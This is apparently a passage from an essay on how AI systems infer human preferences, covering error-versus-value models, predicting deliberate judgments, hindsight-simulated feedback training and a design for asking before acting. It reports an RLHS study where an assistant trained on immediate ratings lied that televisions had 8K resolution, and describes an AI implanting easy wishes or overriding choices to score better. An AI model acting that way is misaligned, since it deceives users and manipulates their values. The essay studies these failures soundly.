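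The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe each bias in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation, so this part of the case is argued rather than proved. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character.

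Looking inside the person's brain might help. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to stay in the hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. She would make the same choice with either aim. If we could read how her brain reached the decision, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. But we would first have to work out which parts of her brain represent the cards.

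Forecasting what someone will say or do doesn't require separating their errors from their values. An AI does need to separate them if it treats the predicted choice as something worth providing. For example, a smoker who wants to quit will very probably buy cigarettes tomorrow, but that forecast doesn't show whether buying them serves his values. Extrapolating someone's preferences always requires the separation, because it means correcting their errors while keeping their values.

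### Models of people who err

People infer one another's values and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. These *normative assumptions* concern which values are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A language model trained on human writing presumably picks up many of them, because people constantly explain each other's mistakes in writing. Its judgement of what counts as a mistake would then reflect the views of the people who wrote the text.

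Designers can also write the assumptions down. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so this person takes the $100. But $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23), so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

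Their main example is a diner who can eat at a vegetarian café or a doughnut shop. A *naive* diner sets out for the café by the shortest route, which passes the doughnut shop, and gives in on the way. A *sophisticated* diner foresees this and takes a longer route. The model considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error. It then uses Bayes' rule to find which ones best explain the diner's movements:

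P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) · P(θ).

Here θ is one complete description of the diner and a is the observed sequence of actions.

Evans and colleagues gave the model three outings in which the diner ate doughnuts twice and took the detour to the café once. The model inferred a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café. A model that didn't account for impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as a random error. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54 per cent thought the diner preferred the café. The stated margin of error was 7 points either way, so the experiment doesn't rule out an even split.

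If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the diner may instead have gone that way because they thought it was open. When people wrote their own explanations of such outings, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked these explanations similarly. An extrapolation of the diner's preferences has to include this uncertainty. If an AI knows only that the odds are about three to two that the diner prefers the café, it should ask before booking a table.

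The model avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by allowing only the mistakes on its list. It assigns zero probability to the reversed chooser, which seems right. But if someone makes a mistake that isn't on the list, the model can only treat it as a preference or as noise. For example, it would probably infer that the professor whose students trained him to stand on the left likes the left side of the room. Evans and colleagues also judged the model by how well it matched human opinion, so their test could not show that its inferences about a person were more accurate than an onlooker's.

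*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, relaxes the assumption that people already know how to get what they want. It considers an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. In one version, the learner's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In another, the learner comes to choose better options more often than worse ones, though not every time. The researchers prove guarantees for some algorithms that infer the learner's preferences, and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

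This approach suits someone who has just moved to a town and is finding out which restaurants are good, because their later choices are better evidence of their tastes than their earlier ones. But it assumes that the learner's aim stays the same while their skill improves. New parents and Giang, who learned to enjoy frivolity, change their aims as they learn, so their later choices may be good evidence about a different set of values.

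### Quick answers and slow ones

If a reflection procedure is short enough for people to complete, we can observe the result that an extrapolation is meant to predict. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tried to predict what people would think after several minutes from what they thought after a few seconds. Such predictions are useful when careful judgments are hard to collect. A recommender system, for example, can collect millions of clicks but few careful reviews.

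More than 800 people gave about 25,000 answers, each as a probability. In an estimation task, they judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for instance whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They had 15 seconds for a quick answer, then could revise it for another minute and again for another three minutes. In a politics task, they judged whether a public figure's statement was true. They could search the web, and had 30 seconds, then 90, then six minutes.

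The algorithms had to predict slow answers that the researchers had held back. In the hardest version, the researchers also hid about 97 per cent of the slow answers from the training data. The table gives the average squared difference between predicted and actual slow answers, so lower is better.

| Prediction method | Estimation, slow answers available | Estimation, most hidden | Politics, slow answers available | Politics, most hidden |
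|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50 per cent | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| A standard method for recommending films or songs | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Predict the true answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

The best method cut the error by 29 per cent in the estimation task and 10 per cent in the politics task. With most slow answers hidden, the reductions were 19 and 7 per cent, so quick answers helped a little. Predicting the truth was worse than always predicting 50 per cent, because people were often unsure or wrong even after thinking, so an AI that knows the facts still has to learn how a particular person responds to them.

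The regression ignored both who was answering and what the question said, so it predicted what people in general would end up answering. Evans and colleagues report that the quick and slow answers were too similar, that most differences between people looked like noise, and that there were too few questions for the algorithms to learn from the wording. They advise against using the data to test later methods.

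All these questions also had factual answers. The researchers tried a third task that was much closer to value learning. In it, scientists judged how useful a paper would be for their own research, but the researchers could not collect enough data.

The target here is an extrapolation with a short R, a few minutes' thought and sometimes a web search. If the person actually takes those minutes, the extrapolation is also a forecast, so researchers can check it against their judgement. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides for a 2017 workshop, proposes an AI that takes whichever action would get the highest approval after slow judgement. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a page by Ought, which ran the study with Oxford researchers, connects this with a plan to train fast systems on the judgements of people who get more and more help. In principle, that plan could extend a short extrapolation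 in stages, but each stage would need its own check because small errors could build up, as small steps of reflection can.

### Feedback after the consequences

The other way to connect the targets is to change when people give feedback. Developers usually train chatbots on ratings that people give right after a conversation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these ratings depend on how people expect things to turn out, and the chatbot can make those expectations too hopeful. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates what the person does next and the outcome, which the evaluator sees before giving a rating.

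Designers can keep the chatbot's conversation with the user out of the information used to simulate the product. The chatbot then can't get a better simulated outcome by exaggerating, so it has less reason to mislead the user, even if the simulation contains errors.

Liang and colleagues tested this mainly on a shopping assistant. A customer needed a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant could see the details of the three products available. If the customer bought a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when £400 would have been enough scored 0.8. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A larger language model simulated the customer, the evaluator and the world during training. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the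 purchase score, while training on simulated hindsight raised both.

The researchers then recruited 200 people and gave each a shopping requirement and an assistant trained in one of the two ways. After deciding whether to buy something, people rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

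| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they found out what they had bought. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. People's immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained assistant correlated with how well they had actually done, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the assistant trained on immediate ratings.

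A hindsight rating is a forecast of what the user will think later. In this experiment it is also a one-step extrapolation, because the customer learns one more fact while their requirement stays fixed. Fred's choice between the boxes has the same structure. The two targets give different results again when an outcome changes what someone wants. If the product were a subscription to conspiracy videos, training on hindsight ratings would reward the AI for converting Bob to a belief in the conspiracies.

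The study is therefore good evidence against relying on immediate approval, at least for advice with a clear outcome. The evidence is weaker for choices of careers or ideals. The researchers gave participants their requirements, so nobody had to work out what they wanted or had time to change their mind. Liang and colleagues also note that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough for decisions with long chains of consequences.

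### A design that uses both targets

These results suggest a way to combine the targets:

1. The AI starts from what the person asks for and makes a short extrapolation, such as correcting one fact. It states the correction so that the person can check it.
2. It forecasts how the person will later see the result, and treats predicted regret as a warning. Predicted satisfaction never counts as a reason to change the person.
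3. If the request, the extrapolation and the forecast agree, it acts. If they disagree, it explains why and asks.
4. It gives the person time to think, and keeps a dated record of their answers that they can read and revise.

Suppose a man asks his AI to sell his late father's cello to a dealer for £2,000. The AI finds that similar instruments fetch £9,000 and infers that he would refuse the offer if he knew. He can check those prices by looking up recent sales. The AI also forecasts a 40 per cent chance that he will want the cello back within a year. He may already expect to miss it and need the money anyway, so the forecast doesn't show that he is making a mistake. The AI tells him about the prices and the forecast, then asks whether he wants to sell, wait or find another buyer.

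The last step matters because the AI's predictions are not the man's decision. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a definition from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which a person's will is the final judgement they reach by deliberating and then act on. A prediction of that judgement can help the man deliberate, but by this definition he has no will in the matter until he has finished deliberating.

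The design gives these results in cases where the targets caused trouble:

| Case | Short extrapolation | Forecast | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glass of bleach | Against drinking | Severe harm | Keeps the glass from her and explains |
| A lease on a cottage that is just as the man expects | For signing | Regret, because he will come to like cities | Warns him and lets him decide |
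| An angry message to a partner over an imaginary plot | Against sending | No regret soon | Raises the lack of evidence before helping |
| Cheragh's novel | No clear answer | Regret whether or not she writes it | Tells her so and leaves the choice to her |
| Scrolling, after a month of other companies' feeds | No clear answer | Satisfaction | Provides scrolling |

The design fails in the last case, or at least doesn't protect the woman, because she has the facts, is content, and is asking for what she now wants. The dated record is a partial remedy. If she said a month ago that she preferred reading, the AI can show her that answer and ask whether she is happy with the change, though she may say yes.

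A proper test would randomly assign people to an assistant that only follows requests, one that also adds forecasts, one that also adds short extrapolations, or one that adds both. Counting regrets favours forecasts and counting informed agreement favours extrapolations, so a fair trial would report both, along with results that don't depend on opinion, such as money lost. Afterwards, the researchers would tell participants exactly what their assistant did and ask whether they accept it. The researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in regretted decisions from 20 to 15 per cent.

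### Paternalism

An AI that corrects people's wishes may end up running their lives. Yudkowsky's rule for friends is a warning against this. Under the rule, if Fred still disagrees after hearing the argument, his disagreement settles the matter. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are too unreliable at extrapolating one another and that evolution has made them too eager to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He would not trust a politician who claimed to be carrying out Fred's volition while Fred protested. He allows exceptions, such as parents and children, and thinks a powerful genie needs different precautions.

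There is little evidence so far that an AI could extrapolate better than a friend, since the gains in the study of slow answers were modest. Even without an evolved urge to meddle, an AI can have a reason to take over. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if an AI serves someone's inferred values and can control what that person does, it gains by replacing the person's imperfect choices with perfect ones. In their mathematics, this is no worse than ordinary help, because there is no natural default and even failing to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding their values. They acknowledge that their mathematics leaves out self-determination.

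The design therefore needs Yudkowsky's rule as a separate limit. When a choice mainly affects the person making it, their informed refusal should be final. Keeping the glass from the thirsty woman is consistent with this limit, because she would agree as soon as she learned that it contained bleach.

The man who believes in the imaginary plot is a harder case because he may hear the evidence and still want the angry message. The AI can decline to write it, but he can still write it himself, so declining falls short of overriding him. That difference would shrink if he depended on AI for all his letters and every system refused.

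Others will object that the rule protects people too little, because an AI that always gives way will buy cigarettes for a smoker who has heard every argument against them and still wants one now. He can address this by telling the AI in advance which later requests to resist, for how long, and how he can cancel the arrangement. The AI then limits him because he authorized it to, but it still has to decide what to do if he changes his mind for good reasons.

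### What the questions cost

Asking takes up people's time, and too many questions would make an assistant useless. If a mistake would cost L, its probability is q and a question costs c, then asking is worthwhile when

q × L > c,

provided that the answer would prevent the mistake. Suppose a question costs 0.2. For a mistake that costs 10, the AI should ask if the probability is above 2 per cent. For the bleach, which costs 1,000, it should ask if the probability is above 0.02 per cent.

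False alarms make this harder. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are mistakes, and the AI catches 16 of them but also queries 10 per cent of the sound requests. It then asks 114 questions, and only about one in seven is useful. People who get used to needless questions will start agreeing without reading them. If the AI queried only 2 per cent of sound requests, it would ask about 36 questions, and nearly half would be useful. Better predictions are therefore valuable even if the AI never acts on them without asking, because more of its questions are worth answering.

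An AI that never asks questions has drawbacks too. Hoang (2020) points out in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* that a system that is right 99.9999 per cent of the time is still wrong once in a million decisions, and that large recommender systems make billions of decisions a day. He recommends that systems measure their own confidence and ask for help when they are very unsure. He also thinks designers should aim to infer what people want well enough to avoid catastrophes, because an ideal inference is probably out of reach. On that view, an assistant can tolerate small mistakes and save its questions for choices that could do serious harm or be hard to undo.

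### Manipulated assent

An AI that has to get someone's agreement may learn to manufacture it. In the shopping study, the assistant that misled people got an immediate rating of 3.74, which shows how easily this could go unnoticed. A "yes" right after an AI's explanation is very weak evidence if developers trained the AI to get people to say yes.

As precautions, developers can reward the AI for explaining the choice accurately rather than for winning agreement, and use a separate system to look for facts the explanation left out. They can ask people again after those people have seen the consequences. They can also show some users an explanation written by someone who disagrees with the AI. If agreement falls from 90 to 50 per cent with that explanation, nearly half of the original agreement depended on how the AI presented the choice.

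Hindsight helps only if the person's values have stayed the same. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an AI that thinks there is a small chance, ε, that any wishes it implants in someone will count as that person's true values. It compares leaving the person alone with a weighted average:

ε × (value by the implanted wishes) + (1 − ε) × (value by the original ones).

Suppose leaving someone alone is worth 100. Implanting a wish that is very easy to satisfy is worth 200 by the new wish and 99.5 by the person's old values. If the new wish has a weight ε of 1 per cent, the weighted average for implanting it is 2 + 98.5, or about 100.5. This is more than 100, so the AI implants the wish. Afterwards the person approves, and would still approve after seeing every consequence.

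The dated record might reveal a change like this, which the person's later agreement can't, by showing that they never asked for the new wish and that it appeared after the AI began to influence them. Someone other than the AI would have to keep and read the record, because an AI that can change a person's wishes could also learn to explain the change away.
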